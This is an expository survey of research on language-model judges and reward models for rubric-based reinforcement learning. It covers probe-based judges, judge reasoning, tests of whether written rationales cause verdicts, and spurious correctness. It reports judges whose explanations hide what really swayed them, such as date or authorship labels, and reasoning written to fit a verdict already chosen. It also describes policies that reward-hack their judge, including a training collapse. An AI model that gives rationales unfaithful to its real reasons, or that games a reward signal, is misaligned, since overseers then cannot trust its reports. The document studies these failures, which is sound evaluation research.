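Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest test of a rubric applied without written reasoning in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They studied whether a very small model could replace the large, expensive judges that usually apply rubrics during training.

Their judge writes nothing. A language model turns each token it reads into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that reads some property off those numbers. The team gave a model with 1.7 billion parameters, Qwen3-1.7B, a question, an answer and one criterion, and took the hidden state $h_j$ at the last token. The probe turns it into a probability that the answer meets the criterion:

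$$p_j = \sigma(a \cdot h_j + b)$$

The language model stays frozen, and training changes only the weights $a$ and the offset $b$. The reward is the weighted average of the $p_j$. For the probe used in policy training, GPT-4o supplied 3,766 yes-or-no labels on 500 answers for about $2.43.

The team first compared the probe with asking the same model to write a verdict and with comparing the probabilities it gave "Yes" and "No" as the next word. The test used 4,518 decisions on science questions, each with its own rubric. They measured agreement with GPT-4o using macro-F1, which gives met and unmet criteria equal weight and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The written verdicts scored 0.443, the next-word probabilities 0.449 and the probe 0.835.

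Most errors in the written verdicts favored the answer. The model wrongly marked a criterion as met in 33.7% of decisions and wrongly marked one as unmet in 4.2%. For example, one question asks which process releases energy in stars, and the answer is a single phrase about hydrogen fusing into helium. One criterion requires the answer to explain that fusion converts mass into energy. The written verdict marks this criterion as met, while the probe and GPT-4o mark it as unmet. The probe also makes mistakes, such as marking a wavefunction as missing when the answer states it.

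Part of the gap between the probe and the small model's written verdicts comes from training, since only the probe was trained on GPT-4o's labels. The gap therefore doesn't establish that the right answer was encoded in the model but left out of its verdicts. When the team fine-tuned the model to write verdicts like GPT-4o's, its score on the science questions rose to 0.708. On a second test set, which has six criteria for every question, the fine-tuned model's written verdicts had a weighted accuracy of 0.902, against 0.875 for the probe.

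The next experiment used the probe as the reward to train a 4-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on 1,600 science prompts. The comparison policy differed only in its reward, which came from an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdict on each criterion. GPT-4o then scored each policy's answers to 100 held-out prompts, with 1 meaning a perfect answer. The middle column of the table comes from the earlier test on fixed answers, in which the probes had more training data.

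| Source of the reward | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers | Policy's rubric score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.232 (0.170–0.301) |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 (0.490–0.631) |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 (0.573–0.708) |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 (0.514–0.659) |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 (0.432–0.575) |
| 8B judge, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 (0.523–0.662) |

The 1.7B probe produced the best policy, and the larger judge needed 10.7 times as much computing time for its verdicts (24.98 hours against 2.33). Some of that difference comes from the larger judge having 4.7 times as many parameters, not from writing out its judgements. The whole training run took only 1.26 times as long with the larger judge, because much of the judging ran in parallel and the other steps took the same time.

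The gap between 0.643 and 0.594 is less decisive than it looks, because the intervals overlap and each policy comes from a single training run. Xie and colleagues also told the generating judge to output a 0 or a 1 with no explanation. Both judges therefore belong in the "rubric without reasons" cell of the refund table, and the comparison doesn't show how well a judge that reasoned at length would have done.

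A bigger problem is that GPT-4o both labelled the probe's training data and graded the final policies. The probe learned what GPT-4o counts as meeting a criterion, including any quirks, and passed this on to the policy it trained. The generating judge was not trained on GPT-4o's labels, so some of the probe's lead may come from imitating the grader better.

The team ran two checks that didn't depend on GPT-4o's grades. In a blind comparison, a person preferred the probe-trained policy to the untrained one on 72 of 100 questions and the untrained one on 6. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with known answers, training with the probe raised the policy's accuracy from 33.5% to 38.8%. Both checks show that this training improved the policy, but neither compares it with the policy trained on written verdicts.

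The 8B probe agreed most closely with GPT-4o on fixed answers but trained the worst policy. In eight groups of four answers examined late in training, it gave every answer a reward above 0.95, with an average spread within a group of 0.0005. GRPO divides by that spread, so these small differences count as much as large ones, though they may be little more than noise. One test answer from the resulting policy repeated fragments of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and GPT-4o scored it 0.

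Someone inspecting the 8B probe's rewards would have found nearly every criterion marked as met. They could have seen that the marks were useless for ranking, but a scalar score near its ceiling would have shown that too. They would have had to read the answers to learn whether the answers were excellent or the probe had stopped distinguishing good from bad.

### Turning the reasoning on and off

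Two benchmarks compare judges with long reasoning switched on and off. Both ask for a written explanation in either setting, so the judge always writes a short justification, and switching reasoning on adds a long trace before it. These comparisons measure the value of longer reasoning but don't include judges that give no reasons.

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on pairs of answers to questions about images. The researchers wrote ten criteria, five for open-ended tasks such as captioning and five for reasoning tasks such as mathematics. Nine doctoral students decided which answer was better on one criterion at a time. The benchmark contains 1,425 of these decisions and covers each pair on more than one criterion. The selection favours pairs where neither answer is better on every criterion. For example, one caption may be more complete while the other contains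 fewer invented details.

The table gives the share of decisions on which each judge agreed with people. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Judge | Open-ended, thinking off | Open-ended, thinking on | Reasoning, thinking off | Reasoning, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5, 8B | 59.1% | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 54.2% | 60.6% | 56.9% | 70.7% |
| InternVL3.5, 38B | 65.4% | 65.1% | 71.4% | 69.8% |
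| Qwen3-VL, 32B | 65.5% | 64.9% | 71.4% | 73.9% |

Thinking helped the small judges, especially on reasoning tasks, and did little for the large ones. The Qwen rows compare separately trained versions of the model, so their gains may have other causes. InternVL uses the same weights with and without thinking, so it isolates the effect of thinking better.

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a judge marks each criterion separately, which matters more for reading the marks. Xiong and colleagues took the pairs of answers where people preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on another. They counted how often the judge also split on at least one of the same conflicting pairs of criteria. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge did so in only 36% of reasoning cases without thinking, and in 83% with it. In the other 64% of cases without thinking, it named the same winner on all the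 criteria that divided people, so its separate marks amounted to one overall preference.

Training on overall preferences can make this worse. UnifiedReward, a judge fine-tuned on such preferences, split in 22% of the conflicting reasoning cases, compared with 66% for the model it was built from. Three other fine-tuned judges had smaller drops on the reasoning cases, and they split more often than the models they were built from on the open-ended cases.

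Asking about all the criteria in one prompt can also make a judge less likely to distinguish between them. When GPT-4o judged one criterion at a time, it split its verdicts on 66% of the conflicting open-ended cases, but only 39% when it judged them together. GPT-5 was barely affected and became slightly more accurate. In the probe study, GPT-4o labelled the training data by giving verdicts on a whole rubric in one reply, so some labels may reflect its general impression of an answer instead of the criterion in question. The tasks differ, though, since those labels were yes-or-no marks on single answers.

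One of the benchmark's examples shows how written reasons can expose the blurring of criteria. A user asks for a man's age as a single ten-year bracket and for a description of his hair. Response 1 gives "30s" but mentions "period attire" that isn't evident in the photo. Response 2 gives "late 30s to early 40s" and invents nothing. When OpenAI's o4-mini judges one criterion at a time, it prefers Response 1 for completeness and Response 2 for factual accuracy, as people did. When it judges both criteria together, it prefers Response 1 on both. Under factual accuracy, it faults Response 2 for spanning two decades, which is a failure to follow instructions rather than an invented fact.

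A reader who had only the marks would see Response 1 win both criteria and have no cause to suspect a mistake. The misplaced reason shows that the judge answered the wrong question.

Results on the legal benchmark also indicate that longer thinking adds little for strong judges. Huang and colleagues tested five models with and without thinking. Thinking raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.7 points in four of them and lowered it by 0.9 in the fifth, Qwen3-8B. They conclude that thinking usually helps, but each accuracy figure has a standard error of about one point, so most of these differences could be noise. Reference answers helped these judges much more, adding 2.8 to 8.3 points, as the table above shows.

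### When a mark is enough

How much a reader can learn from a mark on a criterion depends mostly on how the criterion is worded. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, a physics question gives the most probable speed of gas molecules and asks for the average time between collisions. The graded answer divides the average distance between collisions by that speed and gets $1.88 \times 10^{-12}$ seconds. It meets six of seven criteria and scores 0.773. The criterion it fails requires converting the most probable speed to the average speed by multiplying by $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, about 1.13. A reader who sees a "No" on that criterion knows what went wrong and can work out that the correct result is about $1.67 \times 10^{-12}$ seconds, so a paragraph of reasoning from the judge would add almost nothing.

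Another example is a reply about comparing two lists of software components. It scores 9 out of 10 and fails one criterion, "Uses clear labeled organization and identifies limitations". The reply might be badly organized, fail to identify limitations, or both, and the "No" doesn't show which. Splitting the criterion in two would fix this without any reasoning from the judge, and would take only one more pass through the probe for each answer.

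Splitting a criterion into smaller ones doesn't help when it calls for judgement. "The email is polite" can't be broken down into parts that everyone would mark the same way. A person who checked 600 of GPT-4o's labels agreed with 90.9% of them, weighted by importance, and the disagreements were mostly about qualities such as completeness, specificity and clarity. Readers are least able to verify these marks on their own, so a written reason is most useful here. If it points to a particular passage, the reader can check that passage and reject the reason as well as the score.

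Written descriptions of each score level, like those in *Writer-R1*, make a score partly readable. A middling score for argument quality might mean, for example, that the evidence is relevant but the answer doesn't explain how it supports the conclusion. This narrows down the problem the judge identified, but it doesn't show where in a 3,000-word essay the problem lies or whether the judge read that part correctly.

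Reasons also help check whether the judge applied the criterion it was given, as in the example of the man's age. They matter most when a judge marks several criteria together or when one answer scores higher on every criterion. A developer could keep the marks for every answer and request reasons only in these cases.

With a probe, however, the reasons would have to come from another model. GPT-4o wrote a short justification for each of its labels, but the probe learned only from the "Yes" or "No" that followed. A developer could ask GPT-4o to explain a mark of 0.30 and might get a sensible paragraph about the email's length, but the probe computed that mark without GPT-4o, as a weighted sum of hidden-state values.

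## Whether the written reasoning produces the verdict

An explanation from GPT-4o can't have produced a probe's score, but when one judge writes both the reasons and the verdict, it is harder to tell whether the reasons led to the verdict or were written to fit a verdict already reached.

Written reasoning can influence a verdict only if it comes first, because a language model writes from left to right. RM-R1 and the other reasoning reward models write their reasoning before the verdict. Many prompted judges give the verdict first and then explain it, so the explanation can at best be an accurate report of how the judge decided.

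Researchers can test faithfulness by changing an irrelevant detail in the prompt, editing the reasoning, or rerunning the model from different points in its reasoning, and then checking whether the verdict changes.

### Changing a cue that shouldn't matter

Suppose a researcher adds a line to the refund comparison claiming that an expert wrote email B, and the judge switches from A to B. Its new rationale is that B is brief. Neither email has changed, so the added line caused the switch, but the rationale omits it.

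In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They labelled one text in each pair as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, then swapped the labels. On the questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when it carried the newer date and 42% when it carried the older one, so the swap changed at least 30 of the 100 verdicts. Neither judge mentioned a label in any explanation, and both credited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

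*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and to labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows the date test for five of them. The shift is the change, in percentage points, in how often a judge picked the first text when the labels were swapped.

| Judge | Shift, questions | Mentions the date | Shift, stories | Mentions the date |
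|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on the stories and never mentioned the date.

The date has some relevance to a factual explanation, since an account from 1950 may be out of date. Gemma and Qwen often gave the date as a reason on the factual questions, so their written reasoning at least disclosed its influence. The date is much harder to justify as a reason when judging stories, but both judges' verdicts still shifted by about 30 points, and their reasoning almost never mentioned it.

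Counting mentions is a rough measure of faithfulness, though. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming a hint, and points out that a model may repeat a hint to reject it. A rationale that omits the date may still be right about the other things that mattered. Both studies of date labels also asked for the verdict before the reason, so they test whether a judge reports its influences afterwards, not whether reasoning written beforehand would have led to the verdict.

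### Fixing the evidence before the preference

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked at how labels affect both verdicts and explanations, and whether a different procedure would help. They built a set of 1,000 summaries of documents on subjects from business to mathematics, and used five open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, the two summaries in a pair were paraphrases by the same language model, so neither deserved to win. The labels said that one came from a language model and the other from older software that extracts sentences. Each judge saw the pairs under five conditions:

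| Condition | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| Truth | The assigned labels |
| Flip | The same labels, swapped |
| Placebo | A credible-looking badge that carries no information |
| Reveal-after | Swapped labels first, then the original ones after the judge has given a verdict |

The study compared three procedures. In the first, the judge gave a verdict and a brief explanation. In the second, it had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion and quoted the passages that supported them, without stating a preference. It could not edit those notes afterwards. It then scored each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only the notes, and the scores determined the winner.

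The ranges below span the five judges. The last row comes from a separate test in which the team padded one summary with redundant text.

| Measure | Verdict and explanation | Criteria first | Evidence fixed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the pair a tie, no labels | about 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Changes its verdict after the reveal | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Explanations that favour the padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

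Fixing the evidence first made the judges much steadier. Only naming the criteria did little against the reveal and made the padding problem worse, perhaps because a criterion such as completeness lets the judge justify rewarding extra words.

Part of the steadiness comes from ties, since a judge that rates nearly every pair equal has few preferences that a label could change. Ties were the right answer for paraphrases, but a reward model that produces many ties gives the policy little to learn from. Even with the fix, a label can influence which passages the judge quotes, because the printed prompt shows the labels next to the summaries while the judge writes its notes.

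Some of the results are hard to interpret. With the plain procedure, verdicts moved towards the favoured summary under the original labels but hardly at all under the swapped ones, which doesn't look like a simple pull from the labels. The paper also reports that explanations drifted by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when the verdict stayed the same. By its formula, the explanations' numerical representations would then point in largely opposite directions, which would be odd for two texts about the same summaries. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the paper also defines.

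Tapwal and colleagues tested only summarization and report no confidence intervals or repeated runs. They describe resistance to cues as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations; a judge that ignored every label could still give reasons that did not produce its verdict.

### Cutting, corrupting and reordering the reasoning

Unlike cue tests, which leave the judge's written reasoning alone, other tests alter that reasoning and check whether the verdict changes. Suppose the judge writes that email A has 110 words, that the limit is 80, and that breaking a hard limit is the worse fault, and then picks B. A researcher can cut the text after the first step and force a verdict. If the judge still picks B, the later steps may not have affected its choice. The researcher can also change 110 to 75 and see whether the judge switches to A.

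Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, object that both edits change the information as well as the reasoning. A judge that reads "75 words" may switch because it trusts any number put in front of it, which doesn't show that its own count decided the original verdict. Their alternative shuffles the steps and leaves each one intact. If $\ell(s)$ is the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens after reasoning $s$, the score over $M$ shuffled versions $\tilde{s}^{(j)}$ is

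$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(\tilde{s}^{(j)}\big)$$

A large $F$ means that the answer depended on the order of the argument. This measure suits mathematics, where each step builds on the last, better than it suits judging. A rationale that lists the order number, the length and the tone as separate points reads much the same in any order, so its $F$ could be near zero even if every point affected the verdict.

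Yu and colleagues also used the score as an extra reward when training a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles. Afterwards, when a hint in the prompt changed its answer, the hint's influence appeared in the model's reasoning 34.0% of the time, compared with 20.2% for the best alternative. Rewarding dependence on the reasoning didn't lower accuracy in this small test. Accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles was 46.8%, compared with 41.8% for training on correct answers alone. However, the score comes from a frozen copy of the starting model, so it measures how that copy uses the text and only indirectly how the trained model does.

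*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) also tests whether a second model can predict the answer from the question and the reasoning. A judge's rationale would pass if the second model could predict the verdict from it. That is useful to readers, but a rationale written to defend a verdict already chosen would pass easily.

### Planting a bad argument

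In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) planted flawed arguments in the reasoning of twelve open-weight models. The models were solving problems, and none was a trained reward model. The benchmark has 7,186 items across seven tasks, including coding, mathematics, legal questions and paper review.

Each model first answered normally. The researchers then placed a flawed argument, which OpenAI's o3 had written to lead to a particular wrong answer, at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. An item counted only if the planted argument contradicted the model's own first conclusion. The model was faithful on that item if three conditions held:

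$$\text{RF} = \chi(o)\;\chi(o')\;\kappa(o,o')$$

Here $o$ is the normal output and $o'$ is the output after the argument is planted. $\chi$ is 1 if the reasoning, explanation and answer all support the same conclusion, or if the output gives a reason for the change in conclusion. $\kappa$ is 1 if the planted argument changed the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer.

To illustrate the score with the refund emails, suppose a judge first picks A, and the researcher then inserts the false claim that A lacks the order number and should lose.

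| What the judge does next | Consistent | Influenced | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the claim and picks B | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Accepts the claim, then picks A without explanation | No | Yes | Unfaithful |
| Points out that A has the number, and picks A | Yes | No | Unfaithful |

Most people would want the third judge, but it fails under the formula because the planted argument changed nothing. The 49.7% of outputs reported as unfaithful therefore probably include some careful reasoning. Careful reasoning can't account for most of them, because Han and colleagues found that the most common failure was inconsistency after planting, as in the second row.

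Faithfulness ranged from 26.1% to 73.3% across models, and model size predicted it poorly. Qwen3 was much more faithful at 32 billion parameters than at 8 billion, but the larger gpt-oss model was less faithful than the smaller one. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Paper review is the task closest to judging, since the model has to decide whether a paper is acceptable. More than half of the items dropped out, mostly because the models already agreed with the planted argument. Models were faithful on 58% of the remaining items, a middling result.

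The result that bears most directly on reward models concerns training. Han and colleagues compared versions of the same model at different stages:

| Training stage | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| After imitating examples | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

The reinforcement learning here mainly rewarded correct answers and proper format, much as outcome-only training rewards a judge for its verdict. RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM went through the same two stages in the same order. Their reasoning may have lost faithfulness in a similar way, though two families of problem-solving models are weak evidence for that. A version of MiMo that went through reinforcement learning without the imitation stage scored 58.7%, about the same as the base model, so reinforcement learning does not necessarily reduce faithfulness.

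### Running the model again from each step

Resampling changes none of the text. A researcher stops the reasoning at some point, lets the model finish many times from there, and counts how often it reaches its original answer. Doing this before and after a step shows how much the step mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, call the difference the step's advantage:

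$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the chance of reaching the original answer from the text $s$ so far, and $Q(s,a)$ is the chance after adding step $a$. Suppose a judge ends by picking refund email B. If 24 of 50 continuations sampled just before the judge writes down email A's word count end in B, and 38 of 50 sampled just after it do, that step has an estimated advantage $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ of $0.76 - 0.48 = 0.28$.

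Du and colleagues sampled 50 continuations per step from small Qwen3 models solving mathematics problems, which were also problem-solvers rather than reward models. In one geometry solution, the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error may be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks read alike, but the first didn't change the chance of reaching the final answer at all. The second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%, a much larger rise than chance would explain with 50 samples.

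Only 1.8% of the steps in one set of solutions moved the outcome by more than 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out those steps from the text. The best untrained judge did better than chance, but it reached only about a ninth of the highest score achievable given the noise in the measurements. Models trained for the task reached roughly half the achievable score on solutions with wrong answers and only 10–20% on correct ones. A person might do better, but someone reading a long trace has little reason to trust their sense of which sentence decided the outcome.

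One of their experiments resembles a judging task. They gave a model with 1.7 billion parameters 100 personal stories in which readers had overwhelmingly found the author to be in the wrong, and asked for its own view. Without a hint, 58% of responses contained at least one reasoning step that affected the outcome. With a hint that the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time, and only 15% of responses contained such a step. The model still wrote out its reasoning, but the hint had usually determined the verdict before that reasoning began.

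A step with an advantage of zero can still be useful. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a strong model always evaluates correctly. The answer depends on each intermediate result, but no single step changes the odds of a correct answer because the model would have written it again anyway. A judge that reliably counts words would show the same pattern.

### What is known about reward models themselves

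No published study seems to have run these three tests on the written reasoning of a trained reward model such as RM-R1. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) claims that a generative reward model's reasoning often justifies a biased decision instead of causing it, but relies on earlier work for support.

The closest experiments change other parts of the system, so they don't test whether a written rationale affects the verdict. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the problem statement from reward models' input and found that scores barely changed, whereas altering numbers in the solution changed them a lot. A model that scores a solution without needing the question is probably judging whether the solution is internally consistent. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) altered the hidden layers of 41 judges and five reward models to find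 where in the network the verdict becomes fixed.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that ordinary judges open with one verdict and reason their way to the other on 0 to 5.5% of pairs, depending on the judge. These reversals may be rare because first choices are usually sound, or because the reasoning usually justifies whichever choice came first.

When a judge reasons first, its verdict follows the text very closely. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), the written verdict had a probability of at least 0.99998 in all 279 responses, because the judge's prose had already committed to it. Reward formulas that use the probability of a verdict word therefore miss most of the judge's uncertainty, which is resolved earlier in the text. Explaining the verdict then requires explaining what produced the commitment in the prose.

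Work on hidden states suggests that models sometimes settle on an answer before writing their reasoning. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) trained probes that could tell which answer a hint had pointed to, even when the model's reasoning never mentioned the hint. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used probes to predict answers that instruction-tuned models had settled on in advance. In the one reasoning model tested, probes predicted the final answer with some success, but pushing the hidden state towards another answer rarely changed the outcome. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) reviews this literature and concludes, as a working hypothesis, that written reasoning often helps but is often an imperfect report of the model's process.

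### When the judge can't do without the reasoning

The main reply to these findings is that they come from tasks where the model didn't need to reason in writing. Du and colleagues cite work by Scott Emmons and others and by Sydney Von Arx, who noted that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. If a judge can't tell at a glance whether an email has 75 or 110 words, it has to count in writing, and its verdict then depends on that count, so a reader who finds a miscount has found the cause of the error.

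Some judging tasks do seem to need written reasoning. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) finds that reasoning improves judgements that require explicit checking, as in mathematics and code. When the better answer is apparent from the surface, reasoning is mostly redundant and can do harm by bringing in irrelevant considerations. The Reward Reasoning Model showed the same divide, with large gains on mathematics and code but none on chat for the larger judge. Written reasoning is probably needed to check a proof, trace a program or test an answer against a numerical limit, but probably not to choose the warmer greeting or the better story.

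RFEval seems to contradict this, because its models were least faithful on code (24%) and mathematics (28%). But how much a model needs written reasoning depends on how hard it finds the problem. Many of RFEval's mathematics problems are at school level, and a strong model may know the answer before it starts writing. Han and colleagues suggest the scores are low because such a model can ignore a planted error and give the right answer without comment. Similarly, Du and colleagues found that on the hardest problem sets almost all solutions contained a step that changed the outcome, while on easier sets fewer did.

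A developer who compares a judge's verdicts with and without reasoning may not be able to trust the reasoning more where the verdicts differ. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) finds that reasoning tends to leave the answer unchanged when the model's initial belief is strong, but that unfaithful reasoning is more common when that belief is weak. The pairs on which reasoning changes the verdict may therefore include many of the unfaithful rationales.

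The reply also doesn't cover the tasks where readers most need a judge's reasons, such as assessing tone and style. A judge can assess these without writing anything down, and a preference for length or a recent date can decide the verdict unnoticed.

### Hidden traces and the explanation on show

All of this applies only if the reader can see the reasoning. Han and colleagues divide a reasoning model's output into a trace, an optional explanation, and the answer. Some providers hide the trace and show users only a summary of it, or only the explanation and the answer.

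The explanation can differ from the trace even when both are visible. In RFEval, the Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 models often failed at the end of the output, where the explanation or answer gave a different conclusion from the reasoning. The Reward Reasoning Model example about multiplication and exponentiation was a milder case, in which the trace went back and forth but the explanation sounded certain.

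Most of the tests also can't be run when the trace is hidden. Han and colleagues report that closed models often come with integrity checks, such as signatures on the trace, that prevent researchers from editing it. When they supplied the flawed argument as a separate message instead, the models often treated it as something the user had written. Researchers also can't resample from the middle of a trace they can't see. They can still swap labels and see whether the verdict changes, but they can check only the explanation for a mention of the label. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the judges that never mentioned the dates, can reason before it replies, and a short reason field wouldn't show whether the dates came up in that reasoning.

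Developers who train with an open-weight judge can avoid this problem by saving the whole trace. Traces can run to thousands of words per judgement, so developers have a strong incentive to save space by keeping only the final explanation. Those who do are in the same position as users of a closed model.

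## Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

Keeping the whole trace lets a reader check a judge's reasons, even when nobody can show that those reasons produced the verdict. Some reasons will be wrong even though the verdict is right, which is called spurious correctness. Outcome-only training gives these judgements full reward.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. Reply A sympathizes and offers three short pieces of advice in a bulleted list. Reply B explains that speaking anxiety involves the amygdala and recommends more practice. The judge correctly picks A, but its reason is that a bulleted list is easier to scan than a paragraph. The reference judgement picks A for its empathy.

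The reward for this pair is correct, but a judge that actually relies on formatting would also pick a cold answer with bullet points over a kind one without them.

### Measuring spurious correctness

Lai and colleagues count how often this happens among the correct verdicts:

$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat{l}_i = l_i \text{ and } v_i = 0]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat{l}_i = l_i]}$$

Here $\hat{l}_i$ is the judge's verdict on pair $i$ and $l_i$ is the label. The value $v_i$ is 1 if a second model, the checker, finds that the rationale matches a reference rationale, and 0 if it doesn't. The fidelity score is the share of all pairs with a correct verdict and a matching rationale. If a judge gets 747 of 1,000 pairs right but 441 of those have rationales that don't match, its spurious rate is 59.0% and its fidelity score is 30.6%.

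The checker lists the factors that decided the reference judgement, then looks for them in the judge's rationale. It is prompted to reject a rationale that misses the key errors, invents reasons or is vague, for example by calling one answer "more detailed". The spurious rate therefore counts irrelevant and incomplete reasons as well as false ones. If the reference judgement for the refund emails was based on the order number, and a judge picks A because "it states the request clearly", its rationale counts as spurious even though the reason is true.

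The rate measures soundness by agreement with a reference, but it doesn't measure faithfulness, because a judge could pick A for its empathy and write about bullet points instead.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

The study's main comparison is between RRM-32B, the larger judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*, and Qwen3-14B, a general language model prompted to act as a judge. On three sets of labelled pairs they are almost equally accurate:

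| Benchmark | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Spurious rate, RRM-32B | Spurious rate, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Lai and colleagues then trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, against each judge. An answer earned +1 if the judge preferred it to a fixed answer from another model, and −1 otherwise. It also earned −1 if it exceeded the fixed answer's length by more than a limit of between 40% and 60%. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on outside benchmarks kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge but collapsed with RRM-32B.

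This is plainly reward hacking, and the accuracy figures did not predict it. It is less clear whether the unsound rationales explain it, because the two judges also differ in size and training, the comparison covers only two training runs, and the paper doesn't identify what the policy learned to exploit. Heavy padding is unlikely to be the cause, given the length limit.

Judges trained specially to reason did not, as a group, give sounder reasons. On HelpSteer3, two versions of RM-R1 with different base models had spurious rates of 32.9% and 50.7%. General models usually gave sounder reasons when they thought longer. The rate fell from 20.5% to 11.7% for GPT-5 and from 44.8% to 34.9% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate instead rose with longer thinking on all three benchmarks, from 24.9% to 29.5% on HelpSteer3.

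### Rewarding only verdicts with matching reasons

R-Align, the training method, modifies outcome-only training by rewarding the judge only if its rationale also passes the check. Gemini 3 Pro, which checked the rationales for the benchmark, was too expensive to call throughout training, so Lai and colleagues used the open-weight gpt-oss-120B instead. Its decisions agreed with Gemini's at F1 scores between 0.84 and 0.91.

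The table shows results on HelpSteer3 for Qwen3 judges of two sizes. The last column is the average score over eight benchmarks for a Qwen3-8B policy trained against each judge. The policy scored 53.9 before training.

| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious rate | Fidelity score | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 72.9% | 45.8% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| 8B, outcome-only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
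| 8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| 14B, outcome-only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

Outcome-only training made the 14B judge slightly more accurate but made its reasons clearly worse. The smaller judge's reasons barely changed: they improved by about a point on HelpSteer3 and worsened by one or two points on the other benchmarks. Requiring a matching rationale lowered the spurious rate in every case, with little or no loss of accuracy.

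R-Align also gave the best policy at each size. Most of the gain at 14B came from open-ended requests, such as those in Arena-Hard v2, where the policy scored 60.2 against 55.9 with the outcome-only judge. With the 8B judges, the policy's score on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest fell from 67.6 before training to 64.2 with R-Align and 58.3 with the outcome-only judge. But the R-Align policy got worse at following instructions, with its IFBench score falling from 32.0 to 26.9.

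One comparison in the table fits the theory badly. Outcome-only training raised the 14B judge's spurious rate by almost seven points, yet the policy trained with that judge did as well as the policy trained with the untrained one. Lai and colleagues write that high spurious rates "directly drive policy degeneration", but the evidence for that claim comes mainly from RRM-32B.

### Seven judges and one grader

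The main result is that a judge's fidelity score correlates with its policy's average on HelpSteer3 at 0.947, while its accuracy correlates at only 0.366. The gap is about as wide on the other two benchmarks.

These correlations appear to rest on seven judges, the six in the table and RRM-32B. RRM-32B has ordinary accuracy but the lowest fidelity score, and its policy collapsed, so including it greatly widens the gap between the two correlations. Without it, the figures in the table give correlations of 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. Six judges from two base models are too few to tell whether that difference is real. The one judge that failed badly did have the lowest fidelity score, which is useful, but a single failure is weak evidence that fidelity is a good predictor in general.

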